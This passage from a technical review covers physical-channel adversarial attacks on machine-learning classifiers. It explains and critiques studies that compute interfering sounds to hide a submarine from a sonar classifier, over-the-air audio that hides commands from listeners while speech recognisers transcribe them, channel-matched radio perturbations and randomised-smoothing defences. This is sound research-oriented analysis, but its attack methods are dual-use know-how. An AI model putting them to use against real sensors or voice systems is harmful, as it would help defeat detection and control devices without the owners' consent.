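A simulation can understate a classifier's vulnerability when the simulated channels are too few or too similar. *Calibrating the Digital Twin Channel* (2026) compares ray-traced and measured channels in an indoor test at 95 GHz. The delay spread averaged 24 nanoseconds in the simulation and 34 in the measurements. More importantly, it varied by only 0.5 nanoseconds from one simulated channel to the next, compared with 11 for the measured ones. Testing a classifier on the simulated set would therefore use nearly the same channel every time and miss weaknesses that appear at longer delays, even if the search covered every simulated channel.

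### What an assessment must report

Errors in geometry have the largest effect, so a study should first give the positions of the source, the sensor, the attacker and the main reflecting objects, with a tolerance in wavelengths, and repeat the calculation with those positions shifted within the tolerance. It should report whether a shift of a few millimetres makes the attack fail. It should treat the properties of materials the same way and state where the values came from, because standard values from a table and measurements of the actual wall are not equally reliable.

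Movement limits how long a calculated channel remains valid. A person walking at 1 metre per second can change the length of a reflected path by 1 cm in 5 milliseconds, which shifts its phase by 66 degrees at 5.5 GHz. Patel found that rotating the phases of fixed paths matched a fresh calculation for only about 10 milliseconds at 3.5 GHz. A study must therefore report who or what moved, how fast, and how often the attacker updated the signal or the surface.

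Security studies should report the noise level and the classifier's error rate without an attack under the same channel conditions. Saini and colleagues measure the speech-to-noise ratio at the receiver, after adding the room's effect on the sound, because the ratio at the source is a poor predictor of it. Security studies should also measure the ratio of the attacker's signal to noise at the receiver, after including the effects of propagation.

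A study must also state what the attacker knows about the channel. The attacker uses an estimate of the channel to choose a signal or reflector setting, but the victim's sensor receives the result through the real channel. Assuming the attacker has perfect knowledge gives an upper limit on the attack's success, which is useful for a claim of safety. To get a realistic figure, the study must use an estimate that the attacker could obtain from their position, including its errors, and then score the attack in a different, more accurate channel model.

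Finally, researchers have to test the attack in the real medium, with it switched on and off, at positions not used to fit the model. The number of attempts matters because even twenty successes in twenty attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 86%. The results also apply only to the rooms, days and devices tested.

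## Computing an interfering signal through the wave equation

An attacker who adds sound to the water chooses the waveform that a loudspeaker emits, but that sound must travel through the water before it reaches the classifier's detector. Bassett and colleagues showed how to calculate the waveform to emit when a wave equation describes this propagation. In their scenario, a separate device, called the interferer, emits sound to help a submarine pass a fixed detector unnoticed. The detector turns the sound it receives into a spectrogram, which a neural network uses to predict whether a submarine is present.

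### The attacker's problem

Let p(r, t) be the sound pressure at position r and time t. The submarine at r_x emits the signal x(t), and the interferer at r_a emits a(t). The pressure obeys

∂²p/∂t² = c²∇²p + x(t) δ_ε(r − r_x) + a(t) δ_ε(r − r_a)

where c is the speed of sound. The Laplacian, ∇²p, compares the pressure at a point with the pressure immediately around it. Where the surrounding pressure is higher, it pushes the pressure at the point upward, and in this way a disturbance spreads. The function δ_ε is a narrow peak of width ε that feeds each signal into the water at almost a single point. The water is silent at the start, so p and ∂p/∂t are both zero at t = 0.

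A computer can simulate only a limited region, whose edges would normally reflect sound as walls do. To imitate open water beyond the edges, the researchers require that

∂p/∂t + c ∂p/∂n = 0

on every edge, where ∂p/∂n is the rate at which pressure changes in the direction pointing straight out of the region. A wave that meets the edge head-on satisfies this condition exactly and leaves without an echo.

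The detector at r_d receives y(t) = p(r_d, t) and computes the spectrogram S = 10 log₁₀|Fy|², where F is the short-time Fourier transform. The network Φ then produces an output Φ(S). The true label ℓ is 1 if the submarine is present and 0 if it is absent, and the loss L grows as the output moves away from the label. Since a real loudspeaker covers only some frequencies, a matrix P selects the frequencies that the interferer may not use. The attacker's problem is then to

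maximise L(Φ(S), ℓ) over all signals a(t)

subject to the wave equation, the silent start, the absorbing edges and PFa = 0

The last condition means the interferer's signal contains none of the forbidden frequencies. The search starts with a(t) = 0. Each step finds the direction that raises the loss fastest, removes the forbidden frequencies from it, and changes a(t) in the resulting direction.

### One wave simulation in place of many

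The simulation replaces the region with a mesh of 11,836 points and one second of sound with 6,000 time steps. The pressures at all points and times form a list p of 71 million numbers, while the interferer's signal has only 6,000. The update rules for all the time steps together form one linear system,

A p = B a + C x

in which A contains the wave equation and the edge condition, and B and C insert the two signals at their positions. Let Dᵀ select the pressure at the detector. The received signal is then

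y = Dᵀ A⁻¹ (B a + C x)

The obvious way to evaluate this is from right to left. For each trial signal a, the computer simulates the waves across the whole region and keeps only the pressure at the detector. To find the gradient, the standard adjoint method needs a second simulation, which takes a similar amount of computation and carries the gradient of the loss back to the interferer. Both simulations depend on the current a, so the computer has to repeat them at every step of the search.

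Bassett and colleagues evaluate the product from left to right instead. They first compute Zᵀ = DᵀA⁻¹ by solving the adjoint equation

Aᵀ Z = D

and then obtain the received signal for any a from

y = Zᵀ (B a + C x)

Z describes how much a pulse emitted at any mesh point and time contributes to the pressure at the detector at each later time. It depends on the water, the mesh and the detector's position, but not on a, so the computer can calculate it before the search begins.

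Solving the adjoint equation once is enough to get all of Z's roughly 6,000 columns, one for each moment of reception. The simulated water doesn't change with time, so a pulse emitted 60 milliseconds before reception makes the same contribution whether it arrives early or late in the recording. The columns are therefore shifted copies of one another, apart from a small correction at the start.

This adjoint solution effectively contains the impulse response from every mesh point to the detector. The received signal is the sum of two convolutions, y = h_x * x + h_a * a, which is the linear channel model with a second source. If both sources are fixed, h_x and h_a can also be computed with two ordinary simulations, each with a single pulse from one source. The adjoint solution is more useful when a source moves, because it already contains the responses from every point along the route, but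 the detector must stay still.

The gradient follows from the chain rule. The computer differentiates the loss with respect to the received signal, a step that involves only the network and the spectrogram, and multiplies the result by ZᵀB. The table gives the average time per evaluation over 800 runs on one computer with two 8-core processors.

| Network | Loss, new simulation | Loss, stored response | Speed-up | Gradient, standard method | Gradient, stored response | Speed-up |
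|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 6.8 s | 0.070 s | 97 | 13 s | 0.15 s | 87 |
| GoogLeNet | 6.7 s | 0.049 s | 137 | 13 s | 0.11 s | 118 |
| VGG-19 | 6.7 s | 0.10 s | 67 | 13 s | 0.14 s | 93 |

A search with 100 gradient evaluations would take about 22 minutes by the standard method and 11 to 15 seconds with the stored response. The faster method let the researchers compute roughly 2,400 interfering signals in a few hours.

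### Almost every attack succeeded

The simulated region was a 100 m by 100 m square with a sound speed of 1,525 m/s. The submarine and the interferer were both stationary. The submarine was 78.5 m from the detector, and the interferer was on the straight line between them, 7.9 m in front of the submarine.

The sound to be classified was a pure tone at one of 80 frequencies, from 10 to 800 Hz in steps of 10 Hz. Tones up to 400 Hz counted as the submarine and higher tones as harmless traffic. The researchers retrained the final layers of three photograph classifiers (Inception V3, GoogLeNet and VGG-19) on 3,200 noisy spectrograms. Another 800 spectrograms, ten for each frequency, served as the validation set for the attack.

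Without the interferer, the networks classified 97.75%, 97.5% and 95.88% of the validation set correctly. With it, Inception V3 and GoogLeNet got every spectrogram wrong, and VGG-19 got one right, an accuracy of 0.125%. The attack reversed all but one of the networks' roughly 2,330 correct classifications. About half of these reversals hid a submarine, and the other half made harmless traffic look like one.

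The search kept the interferer's signals small by stopping after at most 100 iterations, rather than by explicitly limiting their loudness. Every ten iterations, it checked whether the network's classification had already changed. According to the paper, many interfering signals were much weaker than the submarine's, but it gives figures for only two. In the first, the submarine emitted a 260 Hz tone and the interferer's signal was about 10 times weaker in amplitude. Inception V3's confidence that a submarine was present fell from 99.0% to 0.01%. In the second, with a 70 Hz tone and an interferer nearly 20 times weaker, GoogLeNet's confidence fell from 95.7% to 0.01%.

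In the 70 Hz case, the interferer could not cancel the tone because it could use only frequencies above 100 Hz. One of the few visible changes in the spectrogram is near 1,150 Hz, far from anything the submarine emits. The network evidently relied on parts of the spectrogram that have little to do with the tone. Networks that learned their features from photographs may be especially prone to this, but the study includes no network built for underwater sound for comparison.

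### How little the simulated water restricts the attacker

In uniform, unbounded water, the channel is little more than one gain and one delay, so an attacker can add a chosen waveform at the detector by emitting a louder copy slightly earlier. The main restrictions are the frequency limit and the travel time of 46 milliseconds. The near-perfect success rate is therefore good evidence about the networks but little evidence of how much propagation can hinder an attack. An exact formula gives the response in this case, so a wave solver is unnecessary. The method becomes valuable when the water has boundaries or layers that no simple formula covers.

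In a two-dimensional simulation, a point source also behaves like an infinitely long line source in real water. Its amplitude falls with the square root of distance instead of with distance, and a 100 Hz tone arrives 2.8 times as strong as an equally loud 800 Hz tone. In real open water, spreading alone would weaken both tones equally. Because the interferer and the submarine are at similar distances from the detector, the simulation distorts the balance between low and high frequencies more than it distorts the relative strength of the two sources at one frequency.

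The attacker's knowledge is a larger advantage. The attacker knows the network, the positions, the submarine's signal and timing, and even the noise, because the researchers computed a separate interfering signal for each noisy spectrogram. A real interferer would have to emit its signal before that noise reached the detector. Bassett and colleagues leave finding a universal signal that succeeds whatever the background noise to future work.

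The way the noise was generated probably helped the attack too. In each frequency band, the noise is proportional to the submarine's own received signal, so bands far from the tone are almost silent and even a weak added sound is visible there. In the sea, wind, waves and other ships fill those bands with noise regardless of what the submarine emits, and the interferer would have to be loud enough to stand out from it.

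### Waves that outrun the mesh

The mesh has one point for every 0.84 square metres, or a spacing of roughly 0.9 m. An 800 Hz wave in this water is 1.9 m long, so the mesh has about two points per wavelength, far below the usual six to ten. It provides six points per wavelength only for tones up to about 270 Hz, and ten only up to about 160 Hz.

The standard formula for this type of mesh element and time step, applied to a regular triangular mesh of the same density, gives the resulting speed error. The waves travel about 4% too fast at 260 Hz and about 25% too fast at 800 Hz, where their speed is roughly 1,900 metres per second. These figures are approximate because the actual mesh is slightly irregular.

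Part of the error cancels because both signals cross the same 70.6 m between the interferer and the detector. Over the remaining 7.9 m, the error shifts the phase of the submarine's tone relative to the interferer's by about 17 degrees at 260 Hz, but by more than 270 degrees at 800 Hz. An interfering signal that cancels an 800 Hz tone in the simulation could therefore strengthen it in real water. The error matters less for a signal that adds power in an otherwise empty band, because the spectrogram discards phase.

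The simulation is less accurate at higher frequencies. The paper allows the interferer to use 100 to 6,000 Hz, although 6,000 time steps per second can represent nothing above 3,000 Hz. By the same formula, waves above about 1,300 Hz cannot travel through the mesh. The visible change near 1,150 Hz is close to this limit. At that frequency, the true wavelength is 1.3 m and the computed waves hardly resemble sound in water. Because the researchers tested each signal on the same mesh they used to compute it, readers cannot detect any of these errors from the success rates.

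*StablePDENet* (2026), a study of attacks on neural networks that solve physical equations, avoids the problem by building perturbations only from patterns that its grid can resolve. For the submarine, the equivalent would be to limit the interferer to frequencies below about 270 Hz or to refine the mesh. Six points per wavelength would require about 99,000 mesh points at 800 Hz and 1.4 million at 3,000 Hz, along with shorter time steps. The adjoint method reduces the computation because the computer needs to solve the large system only once.

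The absorbing condition at the edges introduces another error because it fully absorbs only waves that arrive head-on. A wave that arrives at an angle θ from head-on reflects with about (1 − cos θ)/(1 + cos θ) of its amplitude. The submarine is only 5 m from one edge, and sound that reflects off this edge towards the detector hits the edge at θ ≈ 47°. This echo has nearly a fifth of the direct sound's amplitude and is stronger than the interfering signal in either displayed case. Both the network and the attack are therefore fitted to an echo that would not exist in open water.

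### Attacks on recordings of real ships

Real ships produce engine harmonics, propeller noise and changing background sound, which are harder to classify than pure tones. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models*, attacked four networks using two collections of real recordings, ShipsEar and DeepShip. Without an attack, the networks reached more than 90% accuracy on ShipsEar and at least about 78% on DeepShip. They used the gradient of the loss to compute small perturbations, which they added directly to the spectrograms.

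The networks differed widely in how well they resisted the attacks. Using the stronger, iterative attack with the smallest perturbation, Feng and colleagues measured an accuracy on ShipsEar of 84% for ResNet, a convolutional network, but only 8% for one of the transformers. With the largest perturbation, the four networks' accuracies ranged from 0% to 19%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five classes. ResNet tended to mistake both fishing vessels and ocean liners for background noise, which is the result the submarine's crew would want. On DeepShip, many tankers were misclassified as cargo ships, which would be less useful to an attacker trying to hide a vessel's presence.

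These perturbations are changes to the values in a spectrogram, and there may be no sound that produces them. Their strength, 16 to 24 dB below the signal, is therefore not a measure of how loud an interferer would need to be. Using recordings of ships makes this experiment more realistic than one with tones, but it leaves out propagation.

The accuracy without an attack is also uncertain. Feng and colleagues cut the recordings into five-second pieces and then divided the pieces between training and testing, so pieces of one recording could end up in both groups. A network could then score well by recognising the recording instead of the type of ship. Soti, Sone and colleagues (*Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, 2026) could not rule this out for the ShipsEar data, on which a small network scored 0.99 out of 1. They therefore turned to DeepShip and separated whole recordings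 before cutting them up. The results of attacking a network that has memorised recordings may be poor evidence of how the attack would affect one that recognises unfamiliar ships.

Tian, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Transferability of Audio Adversarial Example for Both Frequency- and Time-domain*, relaxed the assumption that the attacker knows the network. They computed perturbations on surrogate models and tested them on other networks. One surrogate took the raw waveform and the other a spectrogram, and the method adjusted their influence so that neither dominated the search. In one set of tests on city sounds, the perturbations fooled ordinary networks in 29% to 69% of cases, but networks trained on adversarial examples in only 6% to 7%. The method also outperformed simpler combinations of surrogates in tests with ShipsEar.

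Tian and colleagues changed the waveform, so a loudspeaker could in principle emit their perturbations. But they fed the altered files directly to the networks without playing them underwater. Their results suggest that an attacker may not need a copy of the exact network, but they don't show whether the perturbations would still work after travelling through water.

Resistance to random noise is poor evidence of resistance to a chosen signal. *Lightweight underwater acoustic time-frequency separation network for efficient marine target recognition* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.2% accuracy when noise is as powerful as the ship's sound, whereas the interferers in the two displayed submarine cases were 20 and 26 dB weaker than their target. The contrast illustrates the point, although the networks and sounds differ too much for a direct comparison.

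Other researchers attack imaging sonar, which emits pulses and forms pictures from their echoes. The survey *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024) describes one attack on seabed images that follows a simple law for how rough surfaces scatter sound. The law restricts the perturbation to changes that reflection could plausibly cause, but it describes the returning echo and doesn't cover how sound from a second source travels through the water.

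### The missing surface, seabed and motion

Bassett and colleagues chose open water so that they could neglect the surface and the seabed. Both would have to be more than about 760 m from the submarine and the detector to keep all their echoes out of a one-second recording. If the submarine and detector were 100 m below a calm surface, the surface echo would travel 215 m and arrive with about 37% of the direct sound's amplitude, several times the strength of the interferer in the displayed cases. The interferer's signal would also echo off the surface. An attacker who knew the surface's position could include both echoes in the calculation, but a signal computed without them might fail.

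Layers in the water and reflections from its boundaries can make recognition harder even without an attacker, as *A Multi-task Learning Balanced Attention Convolutional Neural Network Model* (2025), a study of underwater target recognition, notes. The effect on classifiers is large enough that *Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition* (2024) trains a network specifically to tolerate changes in range, water depth and wind speed. (The word "adversarial" in its title refers to the training method, not to an attacker.)

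The adjoint method can handle layers and a fixed seabed because the equations remain linear and constant in time. A moving sea surface is harder because identical pulses emitted half a second apart have different echoes. The columns of Z are then no longer shifted copies of one another, so the single solution is no longer enough. The attacker could return to the standard adjoint method, with two simulations per gradient, but would also have to know how the surface would move.

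Over longer distances, a channel measurement may be out of date before the attacker can use it. Sound in water takes about 1.3 seconds to travel 1 km and back. *Deep Learning Based Multi-Step Channel Prediction for Adaptive Underwater Acoustic OFDM Systems* (2026), which concerns communication, points out that the channel can change substantially in about the time channel feedback takes. It predicts future states of field-measured channels from past measurements. An attacker could try the same, but would need measurements of the path to the victim's detector, which the victim has no reason to share.

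Radio researchers face a similar difficulty. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Robustness Assessment of DL-Based Automatic Modulation Classification Model via Channel-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* that conventional attacks on radio signal classifiers often fail in practice because channels vary at random, which makes robustness assessments inaccurate. Representative attack examples are difficult to generate underwater, according to the survey *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026). Better channel models are becoming available, such as the learned generator in *Diffusion-based Surrogate Model for Time-varying Underwater Acoustic Channels* (2025), but that paper does not address attacks on classifiers.

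As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test in water of an attack on an underwater sound classifier. Such a test would also show whether a defender could detect the interferer. The interfering signal is timed as intended relative to the submarine's sound only at the detector the attacker computed it for. At a second receiver, the delay between the two signals could differ by up to 10 milliseconds, about the length of one spectrogram window. *Active Localization of Close-range Adversarial Acoustic Sources for Underwater Data Center Surveillance* (2025) uses differences in arrival time and frequency between two receivers to locate a hostile sound source. It corrects for surface and seabed echoes, but it too relies only on simulations.

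## Added signals that must survive the room or the radio channel

In the submarine simulation, the attacker knew exactly how the water would alter the interfering sound. An attacker who plays a sound in someone else's room, or transmits towards someone else's receiver, usually knows the channel only roughly. The added signal must still work after echoes, noise and imperfect equipment have changed it.

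### Why a perturbation that works as a file fails in a room

In 2018, Carlini and Wagner computed small perturbations that made the speech recogniser DeepSpeech transcribe a recording as any phrase they chose. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* reports that the perturbed recordings always fooled DeepSpeech when given to it as files, but never when played through a loudspeaker.

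In such attacks, the loudspeaker plays the whole altered recording, x + δ, so the original and the perturbation pass through the same channel and arrive together. Short echoes change the frequency balance of both in the same way. Long reverberation does more damage because the tail of a loud sound masks the weak details that follow it. If reverberation takes 0.42 seconds to fall by 60 dB, it falls by only 14 dB in the first 100 milliseconds and can still be louder than a perturbation 20 dB below the music. Cheap loudspeakers also drop some frequencies, and the recogniser may divide the new recording into frames at different moments.

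### Optimising over many channels

The remedy is to look for a perturbation that works on average over many channels instead of on one file. If t′ is the label the attacker wants, P a distribution of plausible channels and n random noise, the attacker solves

minimise over δ: average over h from P and n of L( f(h * (x + δ) + n), t′ ) + c‖δ‖

where the last term penalises loud perturbations and c sets how heavily. The computation runs as follows:

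1. Start with δ = 0 and draw one or more impulse responses from P.
2. Convolve x + δ with each response, add noise and run the classifier on the results.
3. Compute the loss for each channel and trace its gradient back to δ. The convolution presents no obstacle, because the received sample n depends on the emitted sample m through the single number h(n − m).
4. Change δ in the direction that lowers the average loss, draw new responses and repeat.
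5. Test the result on channels that played no part in the search, and finally in a real room.

The attacker chooses the added signal δ before knowing the room, so the attacker aims for high average success over rooms. Changes to δ that help in one room and hurt in another cancel in this average, while changes that help in most rooms add up.

Schönherr and colleagues credit the idea to image research by Athalye and colleagues, who 3D-printed a turtle that a network classified as a rifle from almost every angle. Athalye and colleagues averaged over views of the object in their search, and Schönherr and colleagues averaged over room impulse responses instead.

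### From one meeting room to several

In 2018, Yakura and Sakuma hid three phrases, such as "open the door", in two four-second music clips, averaging over 615 measured impulse responses so that the added signals would survive playback. They played the clips to DeepSpeech in a meeting room, with the loudspeaker about half a metre from the microphone. For each of the six combinations of clip and phrase, they found a version that succeeded in all ten playbacks in the room and all ten over FM radio. Of the 25 people who listened to each clip, none heard the hidden phrase, though 32% to 56% noticed something abnormal.

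The 100% success rate applies to selected examples. For one combination, the researchers played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours. A version with a true success rate of 90% has a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten playbacks, so testing 500 versions will tend to produce some perfect scores. The distance was also short enough for the direct sound to dominate the reflections.

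Comparing attacks made with and without room impulse responses gives better evidence that averaging over rooms helps. Besides using the impulse responses, Yakura and Sakuma added white noise during the search and restricted the perturbation to 1,000–4,000 Hz. Without the impulse responses, they could still produce working examples, but the perturbation had to be about 4 dB louder than the music. With them, it could be 9 to 12 dB quieter than the music, a 22- to 36-fold reduction in the perturbation's power. No example worked without the noise or the frequency limit.

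Schönherr and colleagues tested their 2019 attack, Imperio, under harder conditions. They attacked Kaldi, a recogniser that combines a neural network with a search for the most likely word sequence. They created the examples using only simulated rooms, so the attacker needed no access to the real one. They tested the examples in an 8 by 7 metre laboratory with adjustable reverberation, placing the loudspeaker about 3 metres from the microphone. They played each example five times and counted it as successful only if Kaldi produced exactly the attacker's text. For short and long simulated impulse responses, the table shows the word error rate relative to that text and, in brackets, the number of successful examples out of 20.

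| Decay time of the real room | Responses of 512 samples | Responses of 8,192 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 s | 42% (5) | 33% (2) |
| 0.51 s | 69% (1) | 42% (2) |
| 0.65 s | 92% (0) | 69% (2) |

Longer simulated room responses capture more of the reverberation, and they lowered the error rate, especially in reverberant settings. They also made the perturbation louder and quadrupled the computation. Limiting the perturbation to what people can barely hear reduced the best result from five successes to none with short responses, and left two successes with long ones.

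In three ordinary rooms of 31 to 77 square metres, one or two examples out of 20 succeeded when the loudspeaker had a clear line to the microphone. When furniture or a wall blocked that line, the only success came from a loudspeaker outside the office with the door open. In a separate test at distances from 1 to 6 m, errors generally grew with distance, but less steeply beyond about 2 m. Without the hearing limit, errors fell at the larger distances.

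Schönherr and colleagues also report that perturbations for generic rooms outperformed those tailored to the laboratory, and conclude that knowledge of the room is unnecessary. The word error rates support this: for speech, the rate was 42% with generic perturbations and 65% with tailored ones. But across speech, music and birdsong together, each attack produced only six complete successes out of 60. That is too few to tell whether knowing the room helps an attacker who needs the exact text.

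A speaker recogniser outputs only a name, so attacking it should be easier than forcing a speech recogniser to output a whole sentence. *Practical Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that uses an estimated room impulse response when searching for the added signal. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with digital files and 50% of the time over the air.

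### Seven hundred rooms and a newer recogniser

These results are several years old, and speech recognisers have changed since. In March 2026, Protopopov attacked Wav2Vec2, a more recent open model, in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*. He generated over 700 variants of a box-shaped room with a sofa and a curtain, and used all of them at every step of the search instead of drawing a few at a time. The search also included random time shifts, a filter for the loudspeaker and microphone, and a penalty for audible changes.

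A small portable loudspeaker then played one altered recording ten times to a laptop. The recogniser produced the exact target text in four of the ten playbacks, with a word error rate of 9%. Without the simulated rooms, it never produced the text and the word error rate was 87%. The difference in word error rates is too large to be chance, although four successes against none could almost be, with only ten playbacks each. Leaving out the time shifts reduced the successes to one, and leaving out the equipment filter reduced them to two.

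Surprisingly, the attack was more reliable with a penalty for audible changes. Without the penalty, all ten playbacks failed. The improvement may have come from the longer search, because the program raised the penalty only after the attack had worked in every simulated room, which extended the search from one hour to 11.5. Even the best version still sounded like noise in the recording. The paper gives neither the size of the real room nor the distance between the loudspeaker and the laptop.

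### Sounds generated without a channel model

An attack can also survive playback by not relying on a small perturbation. *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer, 2026) attacked systems related to CLAP, a family of models that map sounds and written descriptions into a common numerical space. Many audio programs use a CLAP model as their first stage. The researchers optimised their attacks on four public CLAP models, then tried them on other systems without sending those systems any trial inputs.

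One study compared small perturbations of existing recordings with newly generated sounds. To make a new sound, an audio generator produces, for example, a different gunshot, while a search steers it towards one that CLAP encodes as a hammer. Two unrelated audio models score each candidate, and the program discards it unless at least one still classifies it as a gunshot with at least 90% confidence. No people judged the sounds, so the study does not establish that a listener would hear a gunshot.

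In the playback tests, published in November 2026, a desktop loudspeaker played the sounds outdoors on a busy Hollywood evening and inside a parked car with its windows closed. The microphones were 18 inches (46 cm) directly in front of it. The hardest target was Audio Flamingo 2, an audio-language model whose encoder shares no parameters with the four attacked models. In iPhone recordings, it gave the attacker's chosen label to 18–19% of the generated sounds, but to only 1.25–11.8% of the sounds made with small perturbations. Sounds from the same generator without the adversarial steering received the chosen label in at most 6% of digital tests.

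The small perturbations were roughly 30 dB weaker than the recordings they altered, so street noise could easily cover them, whereas a generated sound carries its misleading features at full strength. This probably explains part of the difference, though Torp and colleagues did not test it. They also used no channel information, so their results show that an attack can survive noise and cheap equipment without optimisation over rooms. But at 46 cm, the direct sound would have dominated any echoes, and the tests did not include an ordinary room.

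### Matching a radio signal to its channel

A radio attacker usually adds a signal to someone else's transmission. The two signals travel through different channels, so the attacker's signal may not arrive in sync with the original.

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, studied this problem in simulation. Their target network recognises modulation, the scheme by which a transmitter encodes data in a radio wave, from 128 complex samples and chooses among 11 types. Let the attacker's channel multiply sample j by h_j, and let g_j be the gradient of the classifier's loss at that sample. For a small perturbation δ, the loss rises by approximately

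ΔL ≈ Re Σⱼ ḡ_j h_j δ_j

where Re takes the real part and the bar denotes the complex conjugate, which reverses a number's phase. If every h_j were 1, the best choice would be a scaled copy of the gradient, δ_j = εg_j, because every term would then be positive. After a real channel, each term has the phase of h_j, and some terms lower the loss. With 128 terms of size 1 and unrelated phases, the sum is typically about 8 in either direction, compared with 128 when all phases agree. In the simulation, an attack that ignored the channel had almost no effect at low power.

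To find the best perturbation for a known channel, suppose the attacker's total power Σ|δ_j|² may not exceed P. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is largest when δ_j is proportional to the conjugate of everything that multiplies it:

δ_j = √P h̄_j g_j / √(Σₖ |h_k g_k|²)

The factor h̄_j cancels the phase the channel adds. The receiver gets h_j δ_j, which is proportional to |h_j|² g_j, so every sample arrives with the phase of the gradient. The attacker also puts most of the power where the channel is strong.

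A more obvious approach is to divide by the channel, so that the receiver gets an exact scaled copy of the gradient. This wastes power on the weakest samples. Take two samples with equal gradients and channel gains of 1 and 0.1. With the same total power, division raises the loss by 0.2 units and the matched signal by 1.0. Kim and colleagues also tried a compromise,

δ_j ∝ h̄_j g_j / (|h_j|² + λ)

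which approaches division when λ is small and the matched signal when λ is large. In the simulations, the matched signal reduced the classifier's accuracy far more than division did. It worked best when the attacker would accept any wrong label, because the search could then choose freely among directions.

### One receiver or several

The same formula explains why the attack is selective. A second receiver has a different channel, h′_j, and receives h′_j h̄_j g_j. The factor h̄_j doesn't cancel the phase of h′_j, so the terms no longer add in phase. In the simulation, a perturbation matched to one receiver had no effect on the other.

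An attacker who wants to mislead two receivers with one signal must compromise between them. Kim and colleagues multiplied each receiver's gradient by the conjugate of its channel, added the results using adjustable weights and scaled the sum to the permitted power. This worked better than computing two complete attacks and adding them. When one channel was stronger on average, the best of the tested weights favoured the receiver with the weaker channel.

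The channel model probably exaggerates how selective the attack is, because it gives each of the 128 samples its own fading coefficient. At a million samples per second, the signal lasts 128 microseconds, whereas a typical channel takes milliseconds to change. If the delays between paths are also short, all the samples share nearly the same coefficient. An attacker who ignored the channel would then be off by a single phase θ and, apart from the change in strength, would keep a fraction cos θ of the intended effect. For a random phase, this fraction exceeds one half in a third of cases, so a perturbation meant for one receiver could mislead another just as often by chance.

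### When the attacker knows the channel only roughly

Kim and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the distribution of channels but not the current channel. The attacker samples many channels from this distribution, computes a matched perturbation for each, and uses principal component analysis to find the direction these perturbations share most strongly. The attacker then transmits a perturbation in that direction.

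The attack became considerably weaker. An attacker with the exact channel and 40 earlier signals did better than one with the exact current signal and only the channel's distribution, so knowing the channel mattered more than knowing the signal. This approach needs some regularity in the channel, such as a steady direct path, because the perturbations would share no preferred phase if the phases were completely random. Sampling rooms avoids this difficulty when a loudspeaker plays the whole altered recording, because the perturbation keeps its phase relative to the original.

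An attacker without access to the classifier can compute the perturbation on a surrogate network. When the surrogate had the same design as the classifier but different training data, the attack performed about as well as the one with rough channel knowledge. When the surrogate had one extra layer, the attack did little better at high power than one that ignored the channel. All these simulations assume that the perturbation arrives synchronised, sample by sample, with the legitimate signal.

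The surrogate can be wrong because of where the attacker recorded its training data. In *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020), a transmitter uses a neural network to check whether a frequency band is free. The attacker wants the transmitter to mistake an occupied band for a free one and transmit over somebody else's signal. To train the surrogate, the attacker records the band from another position and labels each recording by whether the transmitter then transmits, which it does only when its network reports a free band.

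The labels are useful, but the recordings have passed through the attacker's channel, not the victim's. If the attacker is closer to or farther from the signal source than the victim, the surrogate learns from stronger or weaker signals than the target did. The simulations showed that this mismatch severely limits the attack, so copying the network's architecture is not enough. Moving closer to the victim reduces the power the attacker needs, but it improves the surrogate only if it also makes the signals the attacker receives more like the victim's.

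### What the certified defence guarantees

Kim and colleagues defended the modulation classifier with randomised smoothing. They added random noise to copies of the training signals so that the network would learn to give slightly different inputs the same label. A little noise improved accuracy at every attack strength, partly because the network originally had too few training signals, but too much noise reduced accuracy.

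To certify a label, the defender also adds noise when the system is in use. The network labels 20 noisy copies of the received signal, and a statistical test checks whether the most common label leads by more than chance would explain. In one example, the attacker had altered a signal so that the network mistook one modulation type, QAM64, for another, QAM16. The network labeled 14 of the noisy copies correctly and six incorrectly. A split at least this uneven has an 11.5% probability if both labels are equally likely, so the system, which required 95% confidence, returned no label. It would have needed at least 15 matching labels. In another example, all 20 copies received the correct label.

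Passing the test does not prove that the label is correct. It shows which label the network usually gives to signals near the received one, and an attacker who has already moved the signal far enough can win the vote. The guarantee concerns small changes. According to the theorem behind the method, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, if noise with standard deviation σ leaves the label unchanged with probability at least p > ½, no perturbation shorter than

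R = σ z(p)

can change the majority label. Here z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

If all twenty votes agree, p is at least 0.86 with 95% confidence, so z(p) ≈ 1.1. With the noise level in these examples, σ = 0.001, the radius R is about 0.0011. The added noise consists of 256 random numbers, two per sample, and typically has a length of 0.016. The certificate therefore covers only perturbations at least 23 dB weaker than the noise the defender adds. More votes would enlarge the radius somewhat, but a much larger radius needs stronger noise, which lowers accuracy. The limit applies to the perturbation as received, so it holds for any channel the attacker's signal has passed through.

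### Imitating a gesture

Attacks on Wi-Fi sensing target the channel estimate itself, because that is the classifier's input. *WiAdv* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) attacks Widar3.0, a system that recognises hand gestures, using a radio device that transmits signals imitating the multipath of a moving hand. The receiver then measures the pattern of a gesture that nobody has made. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on average.

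A WiAdv attacker must know how the gesture would change the received signal and transmit while the system is receiving. In *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition*, Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues (2026) list WiAdv among several attacks that they say rely on unrealistic assumptions, such as knowledge of the target's architecture and perfect synchronisation with its input.

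### A router that hides its users' movements

Their own system, GRAW, which they presented in September 2026, is meant to protect people from a device in their home that secretly recognises their activities. The attacker in the technical sense is the Wi-Fi router. It alters the pilot symbols it sends, while the device continues to assume the standard ones. If the router adds B to a pilot X, the device estimates

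Ĥ = H(X + B)/X = H(1 + B/X)

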